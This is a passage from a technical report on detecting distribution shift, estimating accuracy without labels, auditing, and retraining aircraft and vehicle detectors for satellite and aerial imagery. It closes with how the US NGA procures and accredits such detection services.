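Some changes appear only in combinations of features. Suppose half the reference images show long shadows and the other half show pale ground, but none show both. If half the new images show both and the rest show neither, each feature is as common as before, so testing them separately would find no change.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares all the features at once. It uses a similarity score κ, which is 1 for two images with identical features and falls towards 0 as they become more different. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, estimate the squared discrepancy between m reference images x and n new images x′ as

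MMD² = [1/(m(m − 1))] Σ κ(xᵢ, xⱼ) + [1/(n(n − 1))] Σ κ(x′ᵢ, x′ⱼ) − [2/(mn)] Σ κ(xᵢ, x′ⱼ)

The first two sums leave out comparisons of an image with itself. The formula adds the average similarity within each group and subtracts twice the average similarity between the groups. If the average similarity is 0.60 among reference images, 0.64 among new images, and 0.50 between the two groups, MMD² is 0.60 + 0.64 − 1.00 = 0.24.

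To find out whether an MMD of 0.24 is unusual, the software pools the images, shuffles them into two random groups many times and recalculates MMD each time. DataEval's *Maximum Mean Discrepancy* defines the p-value as the share of shuffles that give an MMD at least as large as the original. If 12 of 1,000 shuffles do, the p-value is 0.012.

Rabanser and colleagues compared these approaches on small images of handwritten digits and everyday objects. To their surprise, testing features one at a time worked about as well as MMD, even with the Bonferroni correction. The best method tested the original classifier's class probabilities instead of its internal features. It detected 47% of simulated shifts when given 100 images and 70% when given 1,000.

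The method also detected fewer shifts when a smaller share of the images had changed. With 100 images, it detected 64% of shifts when every image had changed, but 25% when only a tenth of them had. A few disguised bombers among hundreds of ordinary tiles would be at least as hard to detect this way.

### Three tools on aerial scenes

Almansour and Tonguz trained three networks on the RESISC45 dataset to classify whole aerial scenes, not to locate objects. They then tested the networks on matching classes from AID and UCMerced, two independently collected datasets. The table shows accuracy on held-out RESISC45 images and on the new datasets.

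| Network | RESISC45 → AID | RESISC45 → UCMerced |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 97.5% → 88.2% | 98.2% → 84.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 97.7% → 91.0% | 98.4% → 88.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | 97.9% → 93.3% | 98.8% → 91.5% |

On UCMerced, ResNet-18 made nearly nine times as many errors as on familiar images, so an alarm would have been justified. Almansour and Tonguz divided the new data into windows of 16, 32 or 64 images and measured how often each test in Alibi-Detect and NannyML detected the shift.

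Detection generally improved with larger windows of images. For ResNet-18 on UCMerced, Alibi-Detect's Cramér–von Mises test consistently detected shifts at a high rate, even with 16 images. NannyML's Hellinger distance, which compares two histograms, detected few shifts with small windows and more with larger ones. The same test could do well with one network or dataset and poorly with another, so these results don't show which test is best for airfields.

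The detection rate is calculated only on shifted windows, and the main results include no false-alarm rate for unshifted ones. A test that always raised an alarm would therefore score 100%. Running the same tests on windows of held-out RESISC45 images would show how often they raise an alarm when there is no shift.

False alarms could be frequent at real airfields. Even a test that works as designed, with a threshold of 0.05, raises a false alarm in about 5% of unchanged windows. An organisation that checked 200 airfields a day would have to investigate about ten false alarms.

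The true number could be much higher, because these tests assume that the images in a window are independent. Sixty-four tiles from one satellite scene share light, season and ground, so they won't resemble a random sample from a worldwide reference set, even if the airfield was in the training data. Comparing the scene with earlier scenes of the same airfield would be fairer. DataEval has a related option that also divides the reference data into windows and sets the alarm limit from how much those windows normally vary.

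### Scoring one image at a time

PyTorch-OOD scores each image separately, so the user doesn't have to wait for a window of images to fill. Its scores include the classifier's highest class probability and the distance between an image's features and those of the training classes.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well such a score separates shifted images from familiar ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen shifted image gets a higher score than a randomly chosen familiar one. Suppose two shifted images score 0.9 and 0.4, and two familiar ones score 0.5 and 0.3. The shifted image has the higher score in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing would give 0.5, and perfect separation would give 1.

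For ResNet-18 on UCMerced, the six methods had AUROCs between 0.71 and 0.77. Almansour and Tonguz report that the methods flagged 83% to 88% of the familiar images when the cut-off was set to catch 95% of the shifted ones. An analyst who reviewed every flagged image would save hardly any work.

A score that is a weak signal for single images can be a strong one when averaged over a window of images. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.77 means that shifted images score about one standard deviation higher on average. Averaging 16 independent images reduces the spread to a quarter, which would raise the AUROC for whole windows above 0.99. Averaging tiles from a single scene would help less because their scores are correlated.

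The study's results also can't be applied directly to aircraft detection. A 100-by-100-pixel box around an airliner covers only about 4% of a 512-by-512-pixel tile, so features of the whole tile mainly describe the ground. Features from inside detected boxes would describe the aircraft better, but they would leave out every aircraft the detector missed.

### Why a drift alarm doesn't measure harm

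The first snow of winter changes almost every pixel at an airfield and may trigger a drift alarm, but an aircraft detector trained on many snowy images could still find all the aircraft. Rabanser and colleagues found a similarly harmless shift in COIL-100, which contains photographs of 100 objects from all sides. They trained a classifier on views from one half of the circle around each object and tested it on views from the other half. The drift detector correctly reported a change, but the classifier was as accurate as before.

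Accuracy can even rise when the data shifts. In *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), a study of models for tabular data, a model that predicts income from US census records was 9.5 points more accurate on women than on men, although all its reference data came from men.

Large windows make harmless alarms more likely because they make tiny differences statistically significant. With 10,000 images in each sample, a KS gap of 0.02 on a single feature gives a p-value below 0.05. One of DataEval's tests therefore treats any window of more than 75 images as if it had 75.

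The aircraft detector's output can be just as ambiguous. If it finds 40 aircraft at a base one week and 15 the next, it may be missing aircraft, or a squadron may have left. The table lists some common signals and ways to investigate them.

| Signal | Possible harmless cause | Possible harmful cause | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image features change | Snow that the detector handles well | Snow that makes it miss aircraft | Label a sample of snowy tiles |
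| Fewer detections | Aircraft left | The detector misses them | Inspect the stands they occupied last week |
| Lower confidence | Harder images, but correct answers | More wrong answers | Label a sample of low-confidence boxes |
| No change | Nothing is wrong | The detector is confidently wrong | Label a random sample |

Monitoring confidence instead of image features can avoid some harmless alarms. DataEval measures the classifier's uncertainty by entropy, H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability of class i. Probabilities of 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02 give an entropy of 0.23, while 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 give 1.08. A change in light doesn't trigger this test if the probabilities stay the same. The test also misses shifts that make the classifier confidently wrong, as happened with many models under heavy cloud in the calibration study by Lehmann and colleagues.

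Other methods test more directly whether a shift harms performance. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) tracks disagreement between models, because ordinary shift tests also raise alarms for harmless changes. This could miss errors that all the models share, for example if none of them were trained on snowy images. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) aims to raise an alarm only when average loss rises too far above its pre-deployment level, while limiting the rate of false alarms.

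A developer can also try to reproduce a shift on images that already have labels. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) propose this approach in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, and they distinguish real changes in the data from faults in the software that prepares it. At an airfield, for example, a brighter image could mean snow or a mistake in colour processing. In their experiments with simulated faults, treating the two causes separately generally improved estimates of current accuracy and of how much a repair would help. The method depends on reproducing the change accurately, which is easier for brightness than for snow on wings.

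### Estimating accuracy from confidence

If a model is well calibrated, its average confidence is an estimate of its accuracy. For example, if a detector returns six boxes at 90% confidence and four at 60%, the expected number of correct boxes is 6 × 0.9 + 4 × 0.6 = 7.8, so the estimated precision is 78%.

NannyML's *Estimation of Performance of the Monitored Model* extends this idea to other metrics for classifiers by estimating how many answers of each kind are right and wrong. Recall is harder to estimate for an aircraft detector, because an aircraft it misses completely has no box and therefore no confidence score.

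Calibration on familiar images may not hold on new ones. *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels* introduces PAPE, which gives more weight to reference examples that resemble the new data and then recalibrates the model. PAPE produced the best estimates in tests with more than 900 combinations of models and US census data, according to a presentation of the method (Kivimäki 2025, *Confidence-based monitoring*). Its estimates are not guaranteed to be accurate under concept shift or for data outside the range of the reference set, such as snowy images when the reference set has none.

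Another method is average thresholded confidence (ATC), from *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022). Suppose a classifier is right on 84% of labelled reference images. The developer finds the confidence level that 84% of those images exceed, for example 0.7. If only 61% of images from a new airfield exceed 0.7, the estimated accuracy there is 61%. In tests on images and text, ATC's estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods.

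Garg and colleagues also proved that no method of this kind works for every shift. The earlier example with airliners and light aircraft illustrates this. The classifier labels 90% of airliners and 20% of light aircraft as airliners, and at the new airfield it labels 34% of all aircraft as airliners. Suppose its training data had equal numbers of the two types. Under label shift, its accuracy at the new airfield is 82%. If instead each of the classifier's two answers is as reliable as it was in training, which a covariate shift could produce, its accuracy is 86%. The share of each answer alone is not enough to tell which figure is right.

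A single correction for all classes can fit the common aircraft types and fail on the rare ones. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) describes MOVAL, a tool that calibrates each class separately and combines several confidence measures. MOVAL reduced the error of accuracy estimates by 43% on real-world classification tasks. The tests used natural and medical images and included classifying images and outlining regions, but not drawing boxes around objects.

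### Estimates built for object detectors

Average precision depends on where the boxes are and what they contain, so some researchers have developed estimates specifically for detectors. These build on *Are Labels Always Necessary for Classifier Accuracy Evaluation?* (2020), which predicted a classifier's accuracy from the difference between its training and test images.

Yoo, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Model Evaluation for Object Detection via Prediction Consistency and Reliability*, examined the overlapping boxes that most detectors produce before keeping the most confident one. They found that a high-confidence box is usually right if its neighbours are also confident, while a low-confidence box that closely matches its discarded neighbours often marks something that isn't an object.

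Their method, PCR, turns these patterns into a consistency score C and a reliability score R, then predicts

estimated mAP = w₀ + w₁C + w₂R

Yoo and colleagues fitted the three weights on labelled images with added noise, blur, fog and other damage, and tested the method on whole datasets left out of the fitting. The table gives the average error, in mAP points, over four detectors and two ways of altering the images. Box stability, an earlier method from *Bounding Box Stability against Feature Dropout Reflects Detector Generalization across Environments* (2024), measures how far boxes move when some of the network's features are randomly switched off.

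| Method | Error for vehicles | Error for pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| PCR | 4.6 | 3.6 |
| Box stability | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| ATC, adapted to boxes | 9.2 | 6.6 |
| Average confidence | 9.3 | 6.0 |

PCR was the most accurate, but an error of 4.6 points is large when the true mAP in one of the two vehicle collections ranged only from near 0 to 40. For one vehicle detector, the error in estimating AP50 was about 10 points. The method also assumes that the pattern learned from fog and noise still applies in a new place. Most of the images were photographs taken on the ground, so a version for detecting aircraft would need new tests and several kinds of labelled satellite images.

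In *Cumulative Consensus Score*, Manoharan, Yin and colleagues (2025) score detectors without labels. They alter each image several times without moving anything in it, run the detector on every copy and measure how well the boxes overlap. When they compared two detectors on road scenes, the one with the more stable boxes usually had the higher F1. Agreement was 95% at one setting, but that setting excluded images where the two scores were close and covered only 36% of the images on which F1 clearly favoured one detector. At a setting that covered 67%, agreement fell to 75%.

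Stable boxes can still be wrong, since a detector can mark the same fuel truck as an aircraft in every copy. The method also gives any image without detections a score of zero, the worst possible, even if the airfield is empty and the detector was right to find nothing. Averaging this score over airfields with very different numbers of aircraft would therefore be misleading.

### TARDIS and maps of unfamiliar ground

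TARDIS, from Ekim and colleagues, marks images that look unfamiliar to an existing model. It needs a collection of unlabelled images from the places where the model will work, as well as some familiar images. It has four steps:

1. Run both sets of images through the model and record features from one of its layers.
2. Group images with similar features into clusters.
3. Label the new images in a cluster "unfamiliar" if familiar images make up less than a set share of it, and "familiar" otherwise.
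4. Train a simple classifier on these provisional labels, then use it to score further images.

Ekim and colleagues tested TARDIS in 17 set-ups, using land-cover images and satellite images of disaster areas. The AUROC ranged from 0.56, when highways were the unfamiliar class, to 1.00 in two other set-ups. It was 0.89 when the model had trained on western Europe and the new images came from eastern Europe. In 13 set-ups, the AUROC was not significantly different from that of a classifier trained with the correct labels.

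Ekim and colleagues report an average AUROC of 0.95 for TARDIS on unfamiliar classes, compared with 0.85 to 0.93 for five other methods. But the ten individual results for TARDIS average only 0.88, so its lead is doubtful. Results also depend heavily on the choice of data. Using the highest class probability as a score gave an average AUROC of 0.92 on changes of place, time and disaster in Ekim and colleagues' study, but only 0.72 in the ResNet-18 test by Almansour and Tonguz.

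Ekim and colleagues then applied TARDIS to a model that outlines farm fields, using 500 familiar images and 1,200 from random places worldwide. TARDIS mostly marked deserts and polar regions as unfamiliar, which makes sense for a model trained on farmland. They estimate that one graphics processor could score all of mainland Africa in under four hours. A similar map for an aircraft detector could help a developer decide which airfields to label first.

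TARDIS assumes that familiar and unfamiliar images form separate clusters, and it needs a fair number of new images and periodic reclustering. The right cut-off depends on how many new images the developer collects. In the farmland test, a cluster counted as unfamiliar if less than 10% of its images came from the familiar set. With 12,000 new images instead of 1,200, familiar images would make up 4% of the total, so most clusters would fall below 10% even if nothing had changed.

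A model also doesn't necessarily fail in an unfamiliar place. Ekim and colleagues found that the farmland model tended to do worse in countries where TARDIS gave less clear-cut scores, but this correlation doesn't show how accurate the model is in any one place.

### Checking a random sample by hand

A labelled audit measures accuracy on the new images without assumptions about the kind of shift. To estimate precision, an analyst draws a random sample of the detector's boxes and checks each one. The required number is approximately

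n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

where p is the expected precision, d is the acceptable error and 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence. For a precision of about 90% and an error of 5 percentage points, n is 3.84 × 0.09 / 0.0025 = 138.3, so the analyst needs 139 boxes. If precision could be anywhere, 385 boxes are enough in every case. At ten seconds each, checking 139 boxes takes about 23 minutes.

The analyst has to sample boxes at random. Checking only the least confident boxes will probably understate precision, and checking only boxes from convenient airfields may give a result that does not apply elsewhere. Boxes from the same scene tend to be right or wrong together, so the audit needs a larger sample. With ten boxes from each airfield and a correlation of 0.1 between their results, the earlier formula for related images gives a factor of 1.9, which raises the sample from 139 boxes to about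 264.

One audit measures only the precision averaged across airfields. Analysts would need to label about 13,900 boxes to measure precision at each of 100 airfields to within 5 points. Comparing precision before and after a change also requires more labels, because both estimates are uncertain. *When to Trust a PFN* treats a drop in accuracy of up to 4.8 points as possible chance variation with 1,280 labelled examples. Its formula makes fewer assumptions than the one above and is more conservative.

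Recall takes much longer to check. The same margin requires about 139 real aircraft that an analyst has found without using the detector's boxes. If there is one aircraft for every 20 tiles, the analyst has to search about 2,780 tiles, which takes 46 hours at a minute per tile.

Searching only tiles where the detector found nothing takes less work but gives a rough estimate of recall. Suppose a detector correctly finds 900 aircraft and reports nothing on 9,500 tiles. An analyst searches 300 of these tiles at random and finds three missed aircraft, which suggests about 95 across all 9,500 and a recall of about 90%. But with only three finds, the number of missed aircraft could plausibly be from 20 to 278, so recall could be between 76% and 98%. This estimate also leaves out aircraft missed on tiles where the detector found others.

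Drift detectors can help developers choose which images to label. Rabanser and colleagues trained a second classifier to tell new images from reference images, then labelled the images it most confidently identified as new. In their tests, this took 100 to 1,000 times fewer labels than labelling every image and was enough to approximate accuracy. At an airfield, though, this method would favour the most unusual images and could make the aircraft detector look worse than it is. A developer could use these images to find out what has gone wrong and a separate random sample to estimate how often it happens.

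## Choosing what to retrain on: generated test images and small targeted datasets

When an audit shows that a detector has lost accuracy, the usual remedy is to train it on more images. Labelling takes time, so a developer has to choose images that will help. In July 2026, a team funded by the US Army Research Laboratory described a method that uses generated images to find a detector's weak spots, then adds about 2,000 real images of each to the training data. The team worked on cars and pickup trucks in aerial photographs at 12.5 centimetres per pixel, not on aircraft seen from orbit.

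### Testing a detector on invented scenes

The earlier experiments on rare aircraft used synthetic images for training. Here they serve as a test. A real test set may contain hardly any snowy industrial estates, but an image generator can produce as many as a developer wants. The method has five steps:

1. Software picks a random combination of scene type, season, weather, and number and colour of vehicles. There are nine scene types, including urban, industrial, desert and forest.
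2. The language model GPT-5 turns the combination into a description of a photograph taken from straight above, and Google's Imagen 3 generates the image.
3. Imagen 3 edits some images to fill gaps in the collection, for example by adding snow or removing cars. Another model checks which conditions each image shows.
4. Two vision models draw boxes around the vehicles, and a person approves or rejects each box.
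5. The developer runs the detector on the images and calculates AP50 for each scene type. A type counts as weak if its AP50 is more than one point below the detector's overall AP50.

The team made 5,453 images this way. The vision models proposed 53,885 boxes, and the human checker approved 58.5% of them. The team estimates that this was about 13 times as fast as drawing boxes by hand. But vehicles that both models missed stay unlabeled, so a detector that finds one is scored as making a false positive. The generator also sometimes left cars in place when told to remove them, or mixed an overhead view and a side view in one image.

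The team trained three detectors (Faster R-CNN, YOLOv8 and ViTDet) on each of three real datasets: DOTAv2, a public collection of overhead images; LINZ, from New Zealand; and UGRC, from Utah. All nine resulting detectors were weak on urban scenes, seven were weak on industrial scenes and two were weak on desert scenes.

The test can show a developer where a detector does badly, but it can't explain the cause. All three detectors trained on DOTAv2 were weak on urban scenes, even though urban and residential scenes are the two most common types in that dataset, at about 26% of the images together. A low score on urban scenes therefore doesn't mean that the training data lacked cities. Cities may be harder because of shadows and tightly parked cars, or Imagen 3's images of them may be less realistic.

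### Adding real images of the weak scenes

The team then collected 2,284 tiles of central Miami, 2,000 of industrial Los Angeles and 2,000 from the edges of Phoenix, each covering 48 by 48 metres. It labelled them with the same vision models and human check, added the relevant ones to each detector's original training data, and retrained the detectors. Each set was at most a tenth the size of the original training data. The table shows AP50 before and after retraining.

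| Detector | Trained on DOTAv2 | Trained on LINZ | Trained on UGRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 93.8 → 94.7 | 87.7 → 95.1 | 80.9 → 93.5 |
| YOLOv8 | 87.2 → 92.3 | 92.7 → 95.8 | 94.2 → 95.9 |
| ViTDet | 86.3 → 95.9 | 91.5 → 96.1 | 81.6 → 95.0 |

The reported improvement of up to 13% is in percentage points. The largest gain, for ViTDet trained on UGRC, was 13.4 points, or 16% of its earlier score. The median gain was 5.1 points. Detectors with low initial scores gained the most, partly because the others had little room to improve.

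All of these scores come from the same generated test images that were used to choose which training images to add, so the improvement is weaker evidence than an improvement on real cities would be. The labelling may also have raised the scores. The same vision models proposed the boxes for both the test images and the new training images, so a detector could gain by learning those models' labelling conventions, such as whether a van counts as a car. Real urban images with independent labels would be a better test.

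The team reports that scores varied across scene types in much the same way on generated and real images. The retraining results fit this, since most of the largest gains were in the scene types the team had added. A developer who wants to rely on generated images for airfields should still check how well the two sets of scores match, because with only nine scene types, a correlation of 0.6 could plausibly be due to chance.

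To test whether the choice of scenes mattered, the team also added the same number of randomly chosen images to DOTAv2, either from LINZ or from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. The random images made Faster R-CNN and YOLOv8 worse on most scene types, while the targeted images raised YOLOv8's score on urban scenes by up to 11.7 points.

This comparison probably favours the targeted images. COCO shows objects from the side, and LINZ comes from another country. Using the same number of images also doesn't give the same number of vehicles. The Miami tiles contain about four approved boxes each. In *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision*, which introduced LINZ, only 1 in 74 training tiles showed a vehicle, although each tile covered less than a tenth of the area of a Miami tile. A fairer control would be random tiles from American cities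 with a similar number of vehicles.

### A new region with only yes-or-no labels

The targeted method needs boxes on the new images. Fang, Jeon and colleagues, who introduced LINZ in a 2025 study, tried to do without the boxes. They had fully labelled images from one region, but for the new region, Utah, they used only a label for whether each tile contained a vehicle.

Their method first trains the image generator Stable Diffusion on tiles from both regions so that it can produce new tiles of either. While it generates a tile, its internal attention maps show which parts of the picture correspond to the word "car". These maps contain less of a region's colour and texture than the tile does, so a detector that learns to find cars in maps from one region may also work on maps from the other.

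Fang and colleagues use this to label the generated Utah tiles. A detector trained on real tiles from the labelled region first marks the cars in generated tiles of that region. A second detector learns to find the same cars in those tiles' attention maps, then marks cars in the maps of generated Utah tiles. They use those marks as labels to train the final detector, then test it on real tiles from a part of Utah kept out of training.

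The table gives AP50 on those tiles after starting from either labelled dataset. All rows except the last use Faster R-CNN.

| Method | What it used from Utah | From LINZ | From DOTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | Nothing | 53.1 | 52.5 |
| Best unsupervised rival | Unlabelled images | 49.2 | 42.4 |
| Best weakly supervised rival | Yes-or-no labels | 63.1 | 68.3 |
| Fang and colleagues | Yes-or-no labels | 69.3 | 75.5 |
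| Best open-vocabulary detector | Nothing | 17.9 | 17.9 |

Across four detector designs, the method scored 4 to 23 points higher than no adaptation. It beat weakly supervised methods by 6 to 10 points, unsupervised methods by 8 to 41 points, and detectors that work from a typed class name by about 50 points or more.

The unsupervised methods try to make a detector treat images from both regions alike, without labels from the new region. In nine of ten comparisons, the adapted detector scored below the same design without adaptation. *ShadowTransfer* (Mittal, Yeh and Ukkusuri, 2026) reports a similar result for models trained to outline shadows in aerial images of three US cities. Six of eight adaptation methods lost more accuracy in a new city, on average, than ordinary training did. Developers should therefore include the unadapted detector in any comparison.

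Even the method with yes-or-no labels recovered only part of the loss. The gap described earlier between detectors trained on Utah images and on New Zealand images was at least 25.7%. This figure is probably in percentage points, since Fang and colleagues usually write point differences as per cent. Their method gained 6 to 16 points on the same move, at most about two thirds of the gap.

Each tile is only 14 metres square, so a "yes" label also locates a car to within a few car lengths. A yes-or-no label for a tile covering a whole apron would give the generator much less information. Vehicles appear in fewer than 1% of the Utah training tiles, so finding enough positive examples could take a lot of searching.

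Neither study covered aircraft. Size alone might not prevent the methods from working on them, because a 15-metre fighter spans 43 pixels at 35 centimetres per pixel, and a car spans about 40 in these aerial images. An airliner wouldn't fit in a 14-metre tile, but a tile with the same number of pixels covers more ground at satellite resolution. Telling aircraft types apart would be harder than locating small vehicles, which is all the detectors had to do in both studies, where they were scored with square boxes of a fixed size. An image generator could draw a convincing fighter with the tail of one type and the wings of another, and training on such images could make types harder to tell apart.

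### Picking individual images to label

A developer who knows that a detector does poorly on snowy airfields may have 50,000 snowy tiles but time to label only 300. Active learning uses the current detector to help choose which ones to label. The simplest version picks the images the detector is least certain about, on the theory that labeling those will improve it most.

With a poor detector, this can be worse than choosing at random. *Foundation-Assisted Active Learning for Object Detection Annotation* (Zhang, Zumbrun and colleagues, 2026) compared selection methods on DIOR, a set of overhead images with 20 classes, including aircraft. The table gives mAP by number of images labelled.

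| How images were chosen | 50 images | 100 images | 300 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 1.2 | 1.6 | 4.0 |
| Least certain class | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.3 |
| Uncertain class or box position | 2.7 | 4.3 | 6.0 |
| Same, then the most varied | 4.7 | 7.2 | 11.3 |

A new detector's boxes are unreliable, so its uncertainty is partly noise. The images it is least certain about also tend to resemble each other, for example because they come from the same region and sensor. Labeling fifty near-identical tiles improves a detector little more than labeling five.

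Zhang and colleagues deal with the first problem by having two general-purpose models outline anything that looks like an object. They then compare the detector's boxes with these outlines. If c is the detector's confidence in the class and m is how well the boxes match, the uncertainty of an object is

u = 1 − 2cm / (c + m)

A box with c = 0.9 and m = 0.9 has an uncertainty of 0.10. If m is only 0.3, the uncertainty rises to 0.55, although the class confidence c is the same. A second step takes the most uncertain images and picks those with objects that look least like any already labelled.

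This score counts only objects that both the detector and the outlining models have found, which is a weakness after a distribution shift. If snow makes the detector miss an aircraft, that aircraft adds nothing to the uncertainty, though it may count in the second step. A developer could add tiles where the outlining models find an aircraft-sized object and the detector finds nothing.

The scores in the table are also very low, because each detector was trained on at most 300 labelled images. A detector already in use has had far more training, so its uncertainty should be a better guide to which images to label, and the advantage over random choice may be smaller. On DOTAv2, the combined method scored slightly lower than an older one when the labelling budget was large.

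### What a detector forgets

After labelling the new images, a developer can quickly fine-tune the existing detector, which means continuing its training from its current weights. But the loss now covers only the new images, so nothing stops the weights from drifting away from values that worked on the old ones. Researchers call the resulting drop in accuracy on the old images catastrophic forgetting.

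*STAR-IOD* (2026) measured forgetting in overhead images. A detector first learned ten DIOR classes, including aircraft, ships and vehicles, and reached an AP50 of 72.7 on them. After fine-tuning on ten other classes, such as stadiums and windmills, its AP50 on the first ten fell to 3.6.

This is an unusually harsh test, because the new training images had no labels for the old classes. Almost a quarter of the images contained objects from those classes, and training treated them all as background, as happened with the unlabelled aircraft in the radar experiments by Xiao and colleagues. Using the old detector's confident predictions as labels for these objects raised the old classes' mAP from 1.5 to 30.4. Penalising the new detector for departing from the old one's output raised it only to 8.3 when used alone. Combining the two methods gave 40.7, close to the original 45.6.

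The old detector's detections are a poor source of labels for the conditions that led to the retraining. If it misses aircraft on snow, its labels will omit them too, so a person should still check those images.

Forgetting can also be severe when the classes stay the same. In *Dual-Selective Network for Domain-Incremental Change Detection*, He, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied networks that compare two images of one place and mark what has changed. They trained 11 standard networks on one dataset, then on a second with the same two labels, "changed" and "unchanged". The networks kept 22% to 47% of their original F1 on the first dataset, while a network designed to limit forgetting kept 70%. Some of the loss may come from differences in how the two datasets define a change. Still, a detector fine-tuned only on snow could plausibly lose accuracy on desert in the same way.

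One alternative is to leave the main network unchanged and train a small added module for each new dataset. *Lightweight Adapter Learning for More Generalized Remote Sensing Change Detection* (2025) reports that this kept more accuracy on old data than ordinary fine-tuning. The software must then select the right module for each image. This is easy when the change is a new satellite, because the image file records the sensor, but harder when it is light snow or a partly disguised aircraft.

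### Mixing old images with new ones

The simplest protection is to keep training on old images as well, as the Army-funded team did with its city scenes. The proportions matter. Suppose a developer has 50,000 old tiles and 2,000 new ones. If every tile counts equally, the new ones make up only 3.8% of the average loss. The developer can instead minimise

(1 − a) × (average loss on old tiles) + a × (average loss on new tiles)

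With a = 0.5, each new tile counts 25 times as much as an old one. The detector may then memorise the 2,000 new tiles, so a developer should try several values of a and compare the results on airfields outside the training set.

Training on all the old images again takes time, which matters when appearances change as quickly as they did for Project Maven. Replay uses a small selection of them instead. *Learning on the Fly* (2026), a study of indoor drone video, compares three ways of choosing these images: at random, by the current detector's lowest recall, or by the largest drop in recall since an earlier version. The last is more closely tied to forgetting, because an image with low recall may just be hazy or badly labelled, and the detector may never have done well on it.

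A detector that learns little has little to forget, so a low rate of forgetting doesn't by itself make a method good. *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Visual Continual Learning with Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2026) tests detectors as they move from photographs to clip art, watercolours and comics. The method with the best final AP forgot slightly more than ordinary fine-tuning. The study averages AP over the four kinds of picture so that the largest test set doesn't dominate. A developer of aircraft detectors could likewise average AP over desert, snow and grass backdrops.

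Retraining from scratch on all the old and new data avoids the usual cause of forgetting and is the safest choice for accuracy if there is time. Xiang and colleagues tested image classifiers and found that most methods for learning in stages ended 10% to 20% below the best achievable result. But a model retrained from scratch can make mistakes the old one didn't, even when its average accuracy is higher.

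### Comparing the old and new detectors on the same aircraft

Suppose two models are each right 90% of the time and their errors are unrelated. Replacing one with the other leaves accuracy at 90%, but 9% of the objects go from right to wrong. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) calls these negative flips and defines their rate as

NFR = (number of cases the old model got right and the new one gets wrong) / N

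where N is the number of test cases. The definition is for classifiers. For a detector, a developer can count the real aircraft that the old version found and the new one misses. Here is an example with 1,000 aircraft at fixed test sites:

| | New detector finds it | New detector misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Old detector found it | 790 | 60 |
| Old detector missed it | 100 | 50 |

Recall rises from 85% to 89%, and the negative flip rate is 6%. With 100 aircraft newly detected and 60 newly missed, the net gain is 40. That is about three times its standard error, which is roughly the square root of 100 + 60, or 12.6. Because aircraft at one airfield are not independent, resampling whole airfields would give a safer estimate of the standard error.

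The developer should look more closely at the 60 lost aircraft than at the average. If 30 of them were at a single base with 40 aircraft, the new detector would find at most 10 of the aircraft there, and an analyst who watches that base would be better off with the old one. The developer should also compare false detections, because a detector can gain recall just by drawing more boxes.

*Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) reports that negative flips in classification are most likely when the number of classes grows, as it does when a new aircraft type is added. An image of a Su-27 that the old model classified correctly by a narrow margin may be misclassified as a newly added fighter that looks similar. *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) finds that starting again from the pretrained model and training on old and new data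 together also produces many negative flips. It proposes blending the weights of the old and new models to reduce them.

The test sites have to stay out of the training data, including the replayed images. Their scores also become too optimistic if a developer uses them to choose among many candidates. If ten equally good detectors each had an independent standard error of one point on the test, the top scorer would appear, on average, about 1.5 points better than it is. This is another reason to choose the candidate on separate validation airfields. The release test also needs some sites with the new conditions, because a detector retrained for snow could pass every test on desert bases without having improved on snow.

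## How aircraft-detection services are checked in use

Many organisations that watch airfields buy detections from a company instead of training their own detector. The company keeps the model and its training images to itself, so its customers can't compare an old and a new version before release, as a developer can. They have to rely on what the supplier publishes and on any checks they can write into a contract or carry out themselves.

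Most public information about how aircraft-detection services are checked in use concerns the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite and other images for the armed forces and policymakers. The agency has also run the image-analysis side of Project Maven since January 2023.

### Buying detections under Luno A

In September 2024 NGA chose ten companies to compete for orders under Luno A, a five-year contract worth up to $290 million for computer analysis of commercial satellite images. One order, worth $3.5 million, went to Maxar Intelligence, now called Vantor. According to Vantor's *Maxar Awarded Contract by NGA to Deliver AI-Powered Object Detection Services* (2025), the company detects and classifies aircraft, ships, ground vehicles and railcars at many sites at once and delivers the results within hours of each image. A second order for similar work,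 worth $24.4 million, went to the satellite company BlackSky, according to NGA (2025).

Maxar's partner Enabled Intelligence helps validate and verify the models, and another partner, Striveworks, provides the platform for running them. A separate validator may catch errors that the developers overlook, but this one works for Maxar, not for NGA. The announcements don't specify which airfields Enabled Intelligence tests on, how often it repeats the tests or what happens if a model fails. They also give no accuracy figures, although the contract may well set accuracy requirements.

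The images come from two satellite fleets, Maxar's own and that of another company, Satellogic. A detector can do well on one fleet's images and poorly on the other's, so NGA would need a separate score for each.

A product listing from the mapping company Esri advertises that Striveworks' platform, Chariot, can automatically send alerts when operating conditions change or a model drifts. The listing does not show whether Maxar or NGA uses this feature for Luno A.

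### What NGA's accreditation covers

In August 2024, NGA announced a scheme called Accreditation of GEOINT (geospatial intelligence) AI Models, or AGAIM. Vice Adm. Frank Whitworth, then the agency's director, said it was needed for positive identification, meaning certainty about what an object is. He told reporters that a mistake could force the country to apologise, according to DefenseScoop's *NGA launches new pilot program to standardize computer vision model accreditation* (2024).

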